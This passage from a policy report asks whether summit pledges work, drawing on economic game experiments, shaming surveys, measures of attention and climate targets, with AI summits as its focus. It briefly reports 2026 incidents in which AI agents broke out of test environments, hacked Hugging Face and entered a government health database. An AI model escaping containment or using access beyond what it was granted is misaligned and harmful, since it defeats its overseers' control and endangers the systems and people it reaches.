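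Review affected what players said they would do more than what they gave. Without it, they proposed targets averaging 79 chips. Grading after the pledges or at the end raised the proposals by about 13 chips, while grading between the rounds had no clear effect. Pledges were somewhat higher in all three versions. Grading after the pledges or between the rounds barely changed the amounts players gave. When grading came at the end, groups gave 19 percent more than groups without review, which lowered the average risk of the loss from 84 to 62 percent. That would be a valuable improvement, but a difference this large would turn up about one time in nine even if review had no effect.

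Any effect of grading at the end must have come from expecting it, since the grades arrived too late to change anything. Barrett and Dannenberg's statistical analysis suggests that players who expected a review set higher targets, which led to higher pledges. Higher pledges made players expect more from one another, and players who expected more gave more. Review had no direct effect on giving. The links are also loose, because people who pledged little nearly always gave little, but people who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot.

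Players graded each other sensibly. Once they could see what each person had given, they rewarded giving and ignored pledges, but at the end they marked down people who had pledged more than they gave. They graded themselves much more generously, with a final average of 2.4, compared with 3.6 from the other players (lower is better). This gap is a reason for caution about self-reports like those at the Seoul summit.

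A single uncooperative player could do a lot of damage. Among the eleven most successful groups, only one contained a player who gave five chips or fewer in the first round. The six groups that were certain to suffer the loss averaged more than one and a half such players, and their other players gave less in response. More conversation may not solve this. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, another game experiment, messages between players improved group results but did not change the behaviour of the real free riders.

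### Why other experiments disagree

*Pledge-and-review in the laboratory* (Lippert and Tremewan, 2021) reports a more encouraging result from 310 participants in Auckland, New Zealand. They played twenty rounds in pairs, with changing partners. Each player had 12 units of money and could put some into a shared pot, which paid each of them three quarters of a unit for every unit in it. In some versions, players first pledged their contributions, and the pledges took effect only if both players approved them. If either objected, each player instead received a separate payment, fixed at 12 units in the simplest version.

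Players paid in an average of 2.6 units without this approval step and 5.5 with it in the simplest version. Their earnings rose by about 10 percent. Without approval, payments fell steeply over the twenty rounds, as they usually do in such games, but they held up in the simplest version with approval.

The veto both protects generous players and lets them punish others. If one player pledges all 12 units and the other pledges 6, they end up with 13.5 and 19.5 units when the deal goes ahead. If the generous player rejects it, that player gives up 1.5 units and the other loses 7.5. Players used the veto against their own financial interest in only a few percent of votes, but the threat of it may have discouraged low pledges.

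The results also count against part of Harstad's bargaining model, in which pledges rise only when players are unsure of one another's patience. Lippert and Tremewan imitated this uncertainty by varying what players would get if the deal failed and keeping the amounts secret until after the pledges. Under the model, players should have pledged all 12 units with the uncertainty and at most 2 without it, but they pledged 6.2 with it and 7.6 without it. The veto seems to work mainly because it lets people cooperate without the risk of being exploited.

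Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, found no benefit from pledges. They used a "public bads" game, in which players earn money by causing harm instead of spending it to prevent harm. Three players each chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units, and each faced a risk of disaster equal to the square of their total output divided by 100, in percent. The best total for the group was 57.6 units, or 19.2 each, which carried a 33 percent risk. Self-interested players would be expected to produce 25.8 each. A player hit by disaster earned nothing that round.

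The 371 participants, recruited at the National University of Singapore, played three ordinary rounds and then fifteen more. Some groups could pledge a limit on output, vote on the full set of pledges and then choose individually whether to join the agreement. Some also faced fines for exceeding their pledges, or competed for reputation points in a contest whose winner had a tree planted in Indonesia.

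| Version of the game | Average output | Joined the agreement | Pledges below the player's earlier output | Kept the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledges | 23.5 | – | – | – |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges and reputation | 23.5 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges and fines | 24.0 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
| Pledges, fines and reputation | 23.6 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

Players kept at least 90 percent of their pledges in every version of the game, but they produced as much as they did without pledges. Most had promised to stay below a level they did not intend to exceed, which is almost exactly what the shallow-promise objection describes. Fines improved compliance without lowering output, because players could avoid them by pledging a high limit or not taking part. The reputation contest may have made pledges less ambitious, though that result is uncertain after correction for multiple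 comparisons.

The results probably differ mainly because players could respond to a low pledge in different ways. In Auckland, a dissatisfied partner could cancel the deal. In Singapore, a majority of three could reject the pledges, but any player could then decline to join, and the others could not penalize that. In Magdeburg, players could only give a bad grade. The AI summits, which have no veto either, are closer to Singapore and Magdeburg. The Auckland game also differed in having two players and no disaster, and each decision directly affected one identifiable person.

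*Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021) used a two-stage game to test whether easy cooperation builds trust for harder cooperation later, as supporters of weak agreements often hope. Starting with an easier problem did not increase trust, and it led to less cooperation when the problem became harder. Pledge and review did not significantly raise cooperation by itself, but it cancelled out the harm from the easy start. One experiment can't settle the matter, but the result is a reason for caution about defending a modest declaration as a first step.

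### Public criticism of broken promises

Survey experiments can measure how much support a government loses among its own voters when it breaks a promise. Researchers give people a short scenario, randomly vary a detail, and compare the answers.

*The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (Tingley and Tomz, 2022) reports four such experiments on American adults. In the main one, 2,884 people read that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut its carbon emissions by 25 percent. Some then read that the government had passed no new laws, and others that it had passed laws cutting emissions by 5 or 25 percent. Half also read that many countries said the United States "should be ashamed of itself". The table shows how many approved of what the government had done.

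| Government's action | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| No new laws | 17% | 16% |
| 5% cut | 64% | 42% |
| 25% cut | 73% | 70% |

Criticism lowered approval only when the government had partly kept its promise. Few people approved of a government that did nothing, even without criticism, and one that had kept its promise had a good defence. Without criticism, approval was 9 points higher for the promised 25 percent cut than for a 5 percent cut. When other countries criticised the 5 percent cut but not the 25 percent cut, the gap was about 30 points. Still, a government that was criticised for the small cut was far more popular than one that did nothing, so the fear of shaming should not make inaction attractive.

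Governments can also undo some of the damage by apologising and promising to do better. When the story added that the United States had done so, the fall in approval for the 5 percent cut shrank from 22 points to 8. A defiant reply helped little. Criticism from allies worked no better than criticism from other countries. Democrats responded more strongly than Republicans, but even Republicans' approval of the small cut fell by 15 points. This makes a nationalist backlash look less likely. New Security Beat, a website on environment and security, also argues that leaders would struggle to rally their people against international climate norms.

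Criticism may do less than praise to persuade a country to join an agreement. In the survey experiment *Catching flies with vinegar or honey?*, people considered a hypothetical treaty banning the use of explosive weapons. Foreign praise increased support for joining it, but foreign shaming did not. This may be because a country that has not joined has no promise to break. If so, criticism would work better on a government that signed a summit statement and ignored it than on one that refused to sign.

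Astrid Dannenberg, Emily Carlton and colleagues surveyed climate negotiators in 2023 for their professional opinions, without the random comparisons that Tingley and Tomz used. The negotiators thought that criticism from non-government organisations would work better than criticism from governments, KPBS (2023) reported, and that the countries with the most at stake would be the most likely to respond. A companion study asked about linking climate and trade policy. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act*, respondents from rich countries with strong institutions, especially in Europe, were the most likely to find such measures legitimate and useful. Others saw them as less legitimate and riskier for cooperation.

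### Students, voters and leaders

Students are useful stand-ins for countries when the question is about incentives, because the temptation to withhold a €1 chip has the same payoff structure as the temptation to let other countries cut their emissions. Uncertain thresholds did damage in both Germany and Australia, in games with different rules, so this finding is better established than the effect of any particular kind of review.

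But students in a five-person game decide alone, so they cannot use outside pressure to win an argument at home, as officials did around the Bonn summit. An experiment in which pledges fail therefore does not refute Putnam's account. Reputation is also weaker in the laboratory. Ministers expect to deal with one another for years, whereas Del Ponte and colleagues point out that their players were anonymous and that nothing they did affected how people saw them afterwards.

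Other simplifications probably make the games' results too optimistic. Barrett and Dannenberg note that their players could see what everyone gave, counted in the same chips, while real countries stated their climate pledges in different terms that are hard to compare. Company safety plans are even harder to compare. Barrett and Dannenberg also warn that free riding generally gets worse in larger groups, which is a serious problem for applying the results to nearly 200 countries but less so for frontier AI, which has few developers.

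Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022), in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, aimed for more realism. At six universities in Germany and Switzerland, students who practise diplomacy as a hobby represented ten countries in day-long negotiations. One committee at each university let every country set its own cuts, and another negotiated a single carbon price for all the countries that supported the agreement. The single price produced larger cuts by 2050, and more countries took part. The cuts that countries set for themselves fell short of the committee's common goal, as pledges had in Magdeburg.

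However, the delegates negotiating a price had a large advantage, because the organisers told them that countries had already agreed to have a common price and that a border tax would accompany it. In reality, reaching that agreement might be the hardest part.

The survey evidence has different limits. Tingley and Tomz told respondents about the foreign criticism, whereas many voters would never hear of it. They also asked whether respondents approved of a policy, and note that the effect on approval of a politician might be smaller. Company heads do not face voters, though they do care about customers, employees and regulators. Tingley and Tomz cite earlier research in which companies won goodwill by taking partial steps on environmental problems, but could lose some of it after criticism from campaign groups. A company that publishes a thin safety plan might lose goodwill in the same way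 if a campaign group reads the plan and the public hears its criticism.

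## Measurements of public and political attention

Criticism of a broken promise has little effect if nobody hears it. Researchers can use newspapers, surveys and official records to check whether reporters, voters and politicians pay more attention to a problem after a summit.

### What the measures miss

Five measures are common, and one can rise while the others stay flat.

| Measure | What researchers count | What they miss |
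|---|---|---|
| News coverage | Articles on a topic, usually in a fixed set of newspapers | Whether anyone read them |
| Search data | How often people look up a term, which Google Trends reports relative to the term's own peak | Why people searched, and countries where few people use Google |
| Repeated surveys | Answers to the same questions before and after an event | What else changed people's minds in between |
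| Speeches and parliamentary records | Speakers or speeches that mention a term | How much they said about it and what they wanted done |
| Declaration wording | How often terms such as "safety" or "innovation" occur | How firmly the signatories committed themselves |

Measurements of political attention in the UN General Debate can depend heavily on the counting method. Every September, leaders and ministers from nearly every country address the General Assembly. *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (2017) describes a collection of these speeches from 1970 to 2014, which average 123 sentences each. A count of speeches that mention AI would give a speech with one sentence on AI the same weight as a speech entirely about it.

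Digital Watch Observatory's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023) found that 94 speakers in the 2023 UN General Assembly debate raised digital subjects, but these subjects took up only 2.5 percent of the text.

### Climate summits, news and opinion

The best evidence on news and opinion comes from the UN climate conferences, which governments have held almost every year since 1995. *Do Global Climate Summits Influence Public Awareness and Policy Preferences* (Bakaki and Bernauer, 2017) reports that news coverage of climate change is sparse for most of the year and peaks around each conference. *The Appeasement Effect of a UN Climate Summit on the German Public* (Brüggemann, De Silva-Schmidt and colleagues, 2017) cites several international newspaper studies, one covering 27 countries, as evidence that the conferences receive intense coverage around the world.

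The 2015 climate conference that produced the Paris Agreement drew heavy coverage, but the 2009 Copenhagen conference, a well-known failure, drew more. Coverage therefore does not reliably indicate what a meeting achieved.

Bakaki and Bernauer tested whether such news changes people's views with an experiment in the United States around the 2014 conference in Lima. They surveyed participants before the conference and again at the end. In between, they sent two short texts to randomly chosen participants. One group read that the talks were useful and making progress, and another read that they were failing. A third group received nothing. Each group had just under 400 people.

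The texts raised awareness of climate change by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. Good and bad news worked about equally well, and the effect was larger among people who started with little awareness. Neither kind of news changed support for climate policies, such as stricter fuel standards or an extra $30 a month on household energy bills.

Even the 3 points may be partly due to how the experiment measured awareness. One of its four questions asked whether people could explain what the climate conference was, and they had just read the answer in the texts. On the other hand, everyone could also see ordinary news about Lima, so the experiment measured only the effect of additional exposure, and the full effect of a summit could be larger.

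Brüggemann and colleagues instead followed 1,121 people in Germany through the Paris conference. They expected strong engagement in Germany because it borders France and has an established green movement. About three-quarters of respondents noticed some coverage, but almost 70 percent did not discuss the conference, look up information or comment online. The table shows some of the answers.

| Share of respondents who | Two weeks before | During | Four weeks after |
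|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the conference's main objective | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Understood the 2 °C limit | 14% | 21% | 21% |
| Knew that global emissions had not fallen | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Thought a global climate agreement would be effective | 25% | 26% | 30% |
| Wanted Germany to play a leading role | 61% | 56% | 56% |
| Intended to become politically active on climate change | 28% | 24% | 27% |

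People learned a few facts about the event but hardly any of the background. They also gained some confidence in global agreements and became less keen for Germany to lead. Brüggemann and colleagues call this an appeasing effect, and suggest that people were satisfied with the deal and saw no need to do more themselves. That would be bad for an agreement built on voluntary pledges, which depend on pressure from voters.

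But the timing doesn't fit this explanation very well. Support for German leadership had already fallen during the conference, before there was a deal to be satisfied with. Only the rise in confidence in global agreements came mainly afterwards. There was also no comparison group, so other news could explain some of the changes. For example, Germany was taking in record numbers of refugees at the time, which may have made people less willing for it to lead on anything else. The changes were small, and the fall in political intentions had mostly reversed a month later.

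A small average change can also hide larger changes in particular groups. Wonneberger, Meijers and Schuck surveyed 876 people in the Netherlands around the same conference, divided them into five groups by their beliefs and involvement, and found that the effect of media coverage differed between the groups. A summit might therefore encourage some people while reassuring or irritating others.

### AI in the UN General Debate

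In September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations in the General Debate mentioned AI. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) took the figure from the closing remarks of the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, who said this was more than had spoken on climate change or human rights. Only five delegations had raised AI four years earlier. That low figure is plausible given the summary in Digital Watch Observatory's *UNGA 77 in brief* (2022), which mentions AI only in passing, in remarks by the Philippines and Rwanda, although the report found that 91 countries and the European Union had raised digital issues that year.

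Four AI summits took place between these two debates, but the first part of the rise came before all of them. AI already featured in 39 speeches in September 2023, about six weeks before the Bletchley summit. Digital Watch Observatory attributed that increase mainly to the launch of ChatGPT. Britain's preparations for Bletchley may have prompted a few leaders to mention AI, but ChatGPT, which millions of people could try, is a much more plausible reason for most of the speeches.

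The later rise is harder to explain because AI systems became more capable while summits and publicised accidents multiplied. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes what else was in the news during the 2026 debate. Just as the Assembly opened, a UN scientific panel reported on a swarm of OpenAI agents, programs that act on their own, which had broken out of their test environments in July and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. The same day, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

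The New Delhi summit had ended seven months earlier, so the incidents are a more likely reason for the attention that September. Earlier summits may still have helped by giving governments positions to repeat when the incidents happened.

A yearly series using one method would help to settle this, but the available counts don't form one. For instance, Digital Watch Observatory's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)* (2025) found that 297 of the 1,281 arguments in the 2025 debate concerned AI and digital issues. It counted arguments rather than speakers and included subjects other than AI.

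### AI in parliaments

Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings across 75 countries also rose by 21 percent, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025*. The Seoul summit took place in May 2024, but annual totals can't show whether the increase came before or after it. Comparing weekly counts of news articles and parliamentary mentions around each summit with the same counts around major product launches would be a much better test of the summits' effect on attention.

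Even then, some of the increase would be automatic, because governments report to their parliaments on summits they attend. The day after the Seoul summit closed, a UK minister made a statement about it to the House of Commons. Such mentions don't show that anyone who wasn't already interested had begun to pay attention.

The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* identifies 1,025 British parliamentary speeches mentioning AI between 2015 and July 2022, with a spike of more than 250 in 2018. The spike was mainly due to a report by a House of Lords committee. Close reading showed that many politicians that year used "AI" as little more than a catchphrase.

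For December 2022 to April 2024, the researchers collected only debates with AI in the title, so the totals are not comparable, though the subjects are still informative. Discussion in 2023 centred on the Bletchley summit, and a new group of remarks about risk appeared around the same time. In 2024, speakers referred less to particular events and more to legislation.

One would expect this if the summit had started a discussion that then turned to legislation. But Britain was the host, so its parliament was more likely than most to take notice. The Lords had also scheduled a debate on advanced AI and its risks for 24 July 2023, more than three months before the summit (House of Lords Library, 2023). British politicians were already worried about AI, and the summit probably gave them another occasion to discuss it.

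### How the declarations changed

The emphasis of the summits' own texts has changed. "Safety" and "risk" dominated the language of Bletchley and Seoul, while "innovation", "governance" and "public good" were prominent in Paris, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. The change had begun with Seoul's broader theme, and New Delhi's focus on spreading the benefits of AI took it further. In the General Debate of September 2025, India had already named inclusion and impact as the watchwords for its summit, Digital Watch Observatory reported.

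Word counts can understate such a change, because a term often stays in a text after governments have stopped giving it priority. In the Paris statement, governments still call for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", but safety is one of seven items in that list, while innovation is a separate priority. The verbs also became weaker. Governments resolved at Bletchley to cooperate on understanding the risks, but in Paris they only "noted" the earlier voluntary safety commitments, which eTrade for all describes as diplomatic language that falls just short of ignoring them.

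A summit can move an issue down the agenda as well as up. The columnist Parmy Olson complained that the 799-word Paris statement had more on economic opportunities than on safety, and noted that the host had renamed the "AI Safety Summit" an "AI Action Summit". eTrade for all welcomed the same change as a turn from speculative dangers to immediate problems. Because Olson and eTrade for all disagree about whether the change was good, their agreement that it happened is fairly convincing.

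The Paris summit may not have caused the shift away from AI safety. Some governments had already lost interest in safety, and the summit's text may mainly have recorded this. Still, by publishing the text, the participants let every other government know that safety was no longer the top priority.

The change did not last. In September 2026, nineteen months after hosting the Paris summit, France called the Security Council meeting on frontier AI risk, which its foreign minister chaired. The French government apparently could not keep the subject in the background once AI agents were breaking into government systems.

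### From attention to policy

Politicians can pay more attention to a problem and still decide to do less about it. The number of witnesses on AI in US congressional hearings rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Yet in 2025 the United States refused to sign the Paris statement and federal policy moved towards deregulation, although individual states passed a record number of AI bills. Industry's share of the witnesses nearly tripled to 37 percent, making companies the largest group, and this shift may have mattered more than the growth in the number of witnesses.

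Counts of speeches that mention AI governance also include objections to it. At the Security Council meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that talks between countries about AI must not turn into a system for governing it worldwide. It also matters which countries are paying attention. The center also reports that a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents was moving forward the same week as the 128 speeches. Because these two countries build most of the frontier models, that deal could affect the risk more than dozens of speeches from countries that build none.

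Attention and policy activity sometimes increase together. The University of Helsinki describes the 2018 House of Lords report as the basis for a £1 billion government deal to support the British AI industry. However, the report and the deal came out in the same month, so the government had probably arranged most of the deal beforehand.

The broadest evidence on this question comes from the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 goals on subjects such as poverty, health and climate that governments adopted at a UN summit in 2015 and aim to meet by 2030. *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (Biermann et al., 2022) reviewed more than 3,000 studies published between 2016 and April 2021. It found that the goals had mainly changed how governments and other institutions understood and talked about sustainable development, and that new laws and changes in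 spending were rare.

The review covers only about the first third of the period, and new language could lead to new budgets later. But Xinhua reported that, with four years left, Rahman told the General Assembly that only a few of the goals were on track and that progress had stalled.

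## Climate targets: the longest record of goals set at summits

Climate goals have a longer record than the development goals. Governments have set them at summits since 1992, when they met in Rio de Janeiro and signed a treaty to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Annual figures track emissions since then.

### How 2 °C became the goal

The Rio treaty did not say how much warming was dangerous, but experts had already suggested an answer. In the 1970s the economist William Nordhaus argued that warming of more than 2 or 3 °C would take the climate outside its range over the past several hundred thousand years. He admitted that this was an unsatisfactory way to set a standard. In 1990 an expert group convened with the Stockholm Environment Institute called 2 °C an upper limit, beyond which the risk of grave damage to ecosystems would rise quickly. The European Union's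 environment ministers adopted the figure in 1996.

Governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree on what should follow the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that capped the emissions of industrialised countries, but they failed. On the last night, a group of leaders that included the American president and the Chinese premier wrote a short accord instead. Several countries objected, so the full conference only "took note" of it. The accord recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2 °C, invited countries to set their own targets, and promised money to poorer ones. All three ideas survived into the Paris Agreement of 2015 and made up much of its design, although the press had treated the Copenhagen summit as a fiasco.

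Calling the 2 °C target "the scientific view" was an exaggeration. Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues (2016), in *A Scientific Critique of the Two-Degree Climate Change Target*, point out that no scientific assessment had justified 2 °C as a safe level. Scientists can estimate the damage at each temperature, but deciding how much to accept is a political choice.

Small island states, some of which could lose most of their land to the sea, wanted a limit of 1.5 °C. They partly succeeded in Paris, where governments agreed to hold warming "well below" 2 °C while "pursuing efforts" towards 1.5 °C, a weaker commitment to the stricter limit. Governments also asked the UN's climate science panel to study the 1.5 °C limit. The panel reported in 2018 that staying near it would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050. Britain, the European Union, Japan and many others then chose 2050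 as their date for net zero. The theory of focal points predicts this clustering around one date, though so far they have only promised to meet it.

### How the Paris cycle works

The Paris Agreement's version of pledge and review has four steps:

1. Each country announces a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution. Each new pledge should go further than the last.
2. Every two years the country reports its emissions and its progress. Experts review the report, and other countries can ask questions.
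3. Every five years, governments take stock of their combined progress. They finished the first stocktake in Dubai in 2023, and the next is due in 2028.
4. Each country then announces a new pledge, which should take account of the stocktake.

The Paris Agreement obliges countries to make pledges but not to achieve them. Nobody can reject a pledge for being too weak, and the committee that oversees compliance cannot penalize countries. The global stocktake assesses the world's collective progress, so it does not rate individual countries.

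The pledges for 2035 were the first to follow a stocktake, so they are the first test of the full cycle. Only 60 of the 193 parties had submitted or announced one by the deadline of 30 September 2025, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. About two-thirds of countries have now submitted theirs. The new pledges have made "a negligible difference" to projected warming, according to *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026), a summary by IIASA, an Austrian research institute that contributed to the UN's assessment.

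### Policies, pledges and the goal

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares promises with results every year in its Emissions Gap Report. Climate Action Tracker, an independent group of analysts, makes similar estimates. The table shows the warming they expect by 2100, compared with pre-industrial levels.

| Estimate | If current policies continue | If countries also meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 |
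|---|---|---|
| UNEP, 2024 | 3.1 °C | 2.6–2.8 °C |
| UNEP, 2025 | 2.8 °C | 2.3–2.5 °C |
| UNEP, October 2026 | 2.8 °C | 2.6 °C |
| Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 | 2.7 °C | 2.6 °C |

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projected warming was 3 to 3.5 °C, according to *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, a summary of UNEP's 2025 report. So projected warming has fallen by perhaps half a degree in eleven years, and most of that drop came early. In its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), Climate Action Tracker finds that climate action has "essentially stalled for five consecutive years", with advances in some countries cancelling out retreats in others.

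Small year-to-year changes in projected warming mean little. UNEP's projections fell by 0.3 °C between 2024 and 2025, but a third of the drop came from a change in method, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) adds that the coming American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel another 0.1 °C. Anne Olhoff, one of UNEP's authors, told journalists that this year's outlook is worse because of that withdrawal and because researchers revised their figures for past emissions upwards (RTL Today, *2.6°C guaranteed*, 2026). Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets has an effect of only 0.06 to 0.07 °C.

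The table also shows that policies fall short of pledges by only 0.1 to 0.2 °C. The gap is small mostly because the pledges are weak. Joeri Rogelj, another author of UNEP's report, wrote in October 2026 that many countries still need stronger policies to meet their pledges, while those on track have typically set targets much weaker than where current trends would take them anyway. Climate Action Tracker corrects for this by ignoring a country's target and using its policies when the target would allow more emissions than the policies are likely to produce. The pattern fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's account of shallow promises.

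The gap between pledges and the goal is much larger. UNEP's emissions gap is the difference between what the world would emit in a given year if countries met their pledges and what it could emit on a path to the goal. The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. The table lists the cuts from that level, taken from UNEP's executive summary as reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

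| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries meet their pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Path that keeps warming below 2 °C | 11% | 24% |
| Path that returns to 1.5 °C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

Even if countries fulfil their most ambitious pledges, which depend on conditions such as receiving foreign aid, their emissions in 2035 will be 6 billion tonnes above the 2 °C path and 16 billion tonnes above the 1.5 °C path.

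The second figure would have been 25 billion if UNEP had measured it against the path it used last year, which wrongly assumed that deep cuts had begun in 2020. On the new path, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100. The new path also requires removing some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, about eight years of current emissions, by methods that may not work on that scale. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, told reporters that the goal "must now be approached from above", Argus Media reported. UNEP had good scientific reasons for the change, and it published both figures. Still, the gap looks smaller partly because the world fell so far short of the old path that UNEP had to replace it.

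Emissions have not clearly begun to fall. They dipped slightly in 2025, but by far less than the uncertainty in the estimate. They grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

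### The Antalya conference

The latest annual UN climate conference, COP31, opened in Antalya, Turkey, less than three weeks after UNEP published these figures. It ended two days late, on 22 November 2026, without the overarching political text the hosts had planned to call the Antalya Pact. Governments agreed on 36 narrower items, including climate finance and adaptation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

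Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that the European Union threatened to walk out unless the pact mentioned the need to "transition away from fossil fuels". They write for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, and they blame the EU for the collapse. They also report that many developing countries were willing to accept the pact although they thought it weak on finance. An EU negotiator might reply that governments had already agreed to that transition in Dubai in 2023, and that a pact without it would have been a step back. Either way, governments could not agree to repeat something they had all accepted three years earlier.

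Governments also failed to agree on guidance about what national pledges should contain, which drew less attention but may matter more for the Paris cycle. The subject passes automatically to next year's agenda. Countries still choose their own base years and conditions, which makes a weak pledge easier to hide.

### What the Kyoto Protocol changed

None of these figures shows what emissions would have been without the summits. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, so researchers have no group of outsiders to compare with its members. The Kyoto Protocol allows a better comparison because it capped the emissions of fewer than forty countries. The caps applied from 2008 to 2012 and averaged about 5 percent below 1990 levels.

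*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that all 36 countries that took part throughout met their obligations, and only nine had to buy emission credits. But the United States never ratified the treaty, and Canada withdrew rather than face the consequences of missing its target. Much of the reduction also came from the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc, most of it before the Kyoto conference.

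To measure the treaty's effect, researchers have to estimate what its members would have emitted without it. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, compared how emissions changed in countries with and without caps, using data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. A simple comparison could mislead, because countries that expected their emissions to fall anyway may have been more willing to accept a cap. So they used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries had a cap. Countries that join one international institution tend to join others, and joining the court should have no direct effect on emissions. If the countries predicted to have a cap also cut their emissions more, the cap is the likely reason. The method fails if something else, such as stronger public concern for the environment, leads countries both to join the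 court and to emit less.

One study found that Kyoto lowered emissions inside the capped countries by about 7 percent but did not lower their carbon footprints, which add the emissions from making imported goods and subtract those from making exports. Imports accounted for a growing share of those footprints. If a German builder buys Chinese steel instead of German steel, German emissions fall, but the world's may not.

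Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, used another method, generalised synthetic control. It estimates the emissions trends that countries without caps had in common, such as those driven by fuel prices and world growth. It then measures how strongly each capped country followed those trends before the treaty, and projects that relationship forward to estimate what the country would have emitted without Kyoto. Actual emissions were about 7 percent below this estimate. Maamoun called this a "hidden success" because the reduction isn't visible from emissions totals alone.

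The two studies' estimates are nearly the same, but their conclusions about what those estimates mean differ. Maamoun counted only emissions inside each country's borders, as the treaty does, while Aichele and Felbermayr accounted for the emissions from traded goods. Only the world's total emissions matter for the climate, so the footprint is the better test of whether a cap worked. However, Aichele and Felbermayr's data end in 2007, the year before the caps took effect, and cover a period of rapid growth in China's exports, which would have raised imports from China with or without Kyoto.

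By contrast, Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, built a separate comparison for each of several large emitters and found very little evidence of an effect. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other results, because a 7 percent difference is hard to distinguish from chance in a single country. Overall, Kyoto probably reduced its members' emissions by several percent, with a smaller and uncertain effect on the world total. A voluntary declaration would probably achieve less, because Kyoto was a binding treaty with penalties.

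### Did targets or cheap solar power do it?

Cheaper solar panels are the most serious rival explanation for the improved outlook since Paris. Renewable capacity has grown three times faster than experts expected in 2015, according to IIASA, and it is the only area of climate action on track for 2030. A government that builds solar farms because they cost less than coal plants would do so without a summit. Part of the half-degree improvement may also reflect earlier forecasts that were too pessimistic about solar power, rather than any change in what governments wanted to do.

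Climate policy helped make solar panels cheap. The price of a panel has fallen by roughly 20 percent each time the total number produced has doubled, so ten doublings cut the price to about a tenth of what it was. That decline depended on people buying the early, expensive panels, and for years most of those buyers had subsidies. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules*, attributed about 60 percent of the fall in costs between 1980 and 2012 to government policies that enlarged the market.

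The best-known of those policies is a German law of 2000 that guaranteed solar producers a high price for twenty years. Germany had a Kyoto target to meet, but it also had a Green party in government, widespread opposition to nuclear power, and a weaker version of the law dating from 1990. Chinese manufacturers then built enormous factories, mainly to sell panels to Europe. Summits therefore deserve some credit for cheap solar power, but they worked through a few governments that already wanted it, as one would expect from Putnam's account of Bonn.

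Cheap technology also cannot be the whole explanation. Solar power kept getting cheaper after 2021, but the projections stopped improving because energy demand rose and some governments built new fossil fuel plants or repealed climate policies. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's, partly because power companies burned more coal. Turkey, the host of COP31, had the next-largest increase.

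If the reply is right, a target can matter most by changing countries' incentives. Early on, each country gained by letting others pay for clean energy. Once a few countries had paid for solar panels when they were expensive, many others could both cut emissions and save money.

### The hundred billion dollars

At Copenhagen, rich countries also set an unusually clear target, promising to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer countries cut emissions and prepare for a warmer climate. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that tracks the total, recorded about $52 billion in 2013, $83 billion in 2020 and $90 billion in 2021. Donors met the target two years late, in 2022, when the total reached about $116 billion.

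Because the promise had a number and a date, it was clear that it had not been met. Before the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, the British hosts had Germany and Canada prepare a plan for delivering the money, with a new estimate of when it would arrive. A vague promise to "scale up support" would probably have caused less embarrassment. The promise gave critics a specific target to cite, but it is unknown whether the money would have grown as fast without it.

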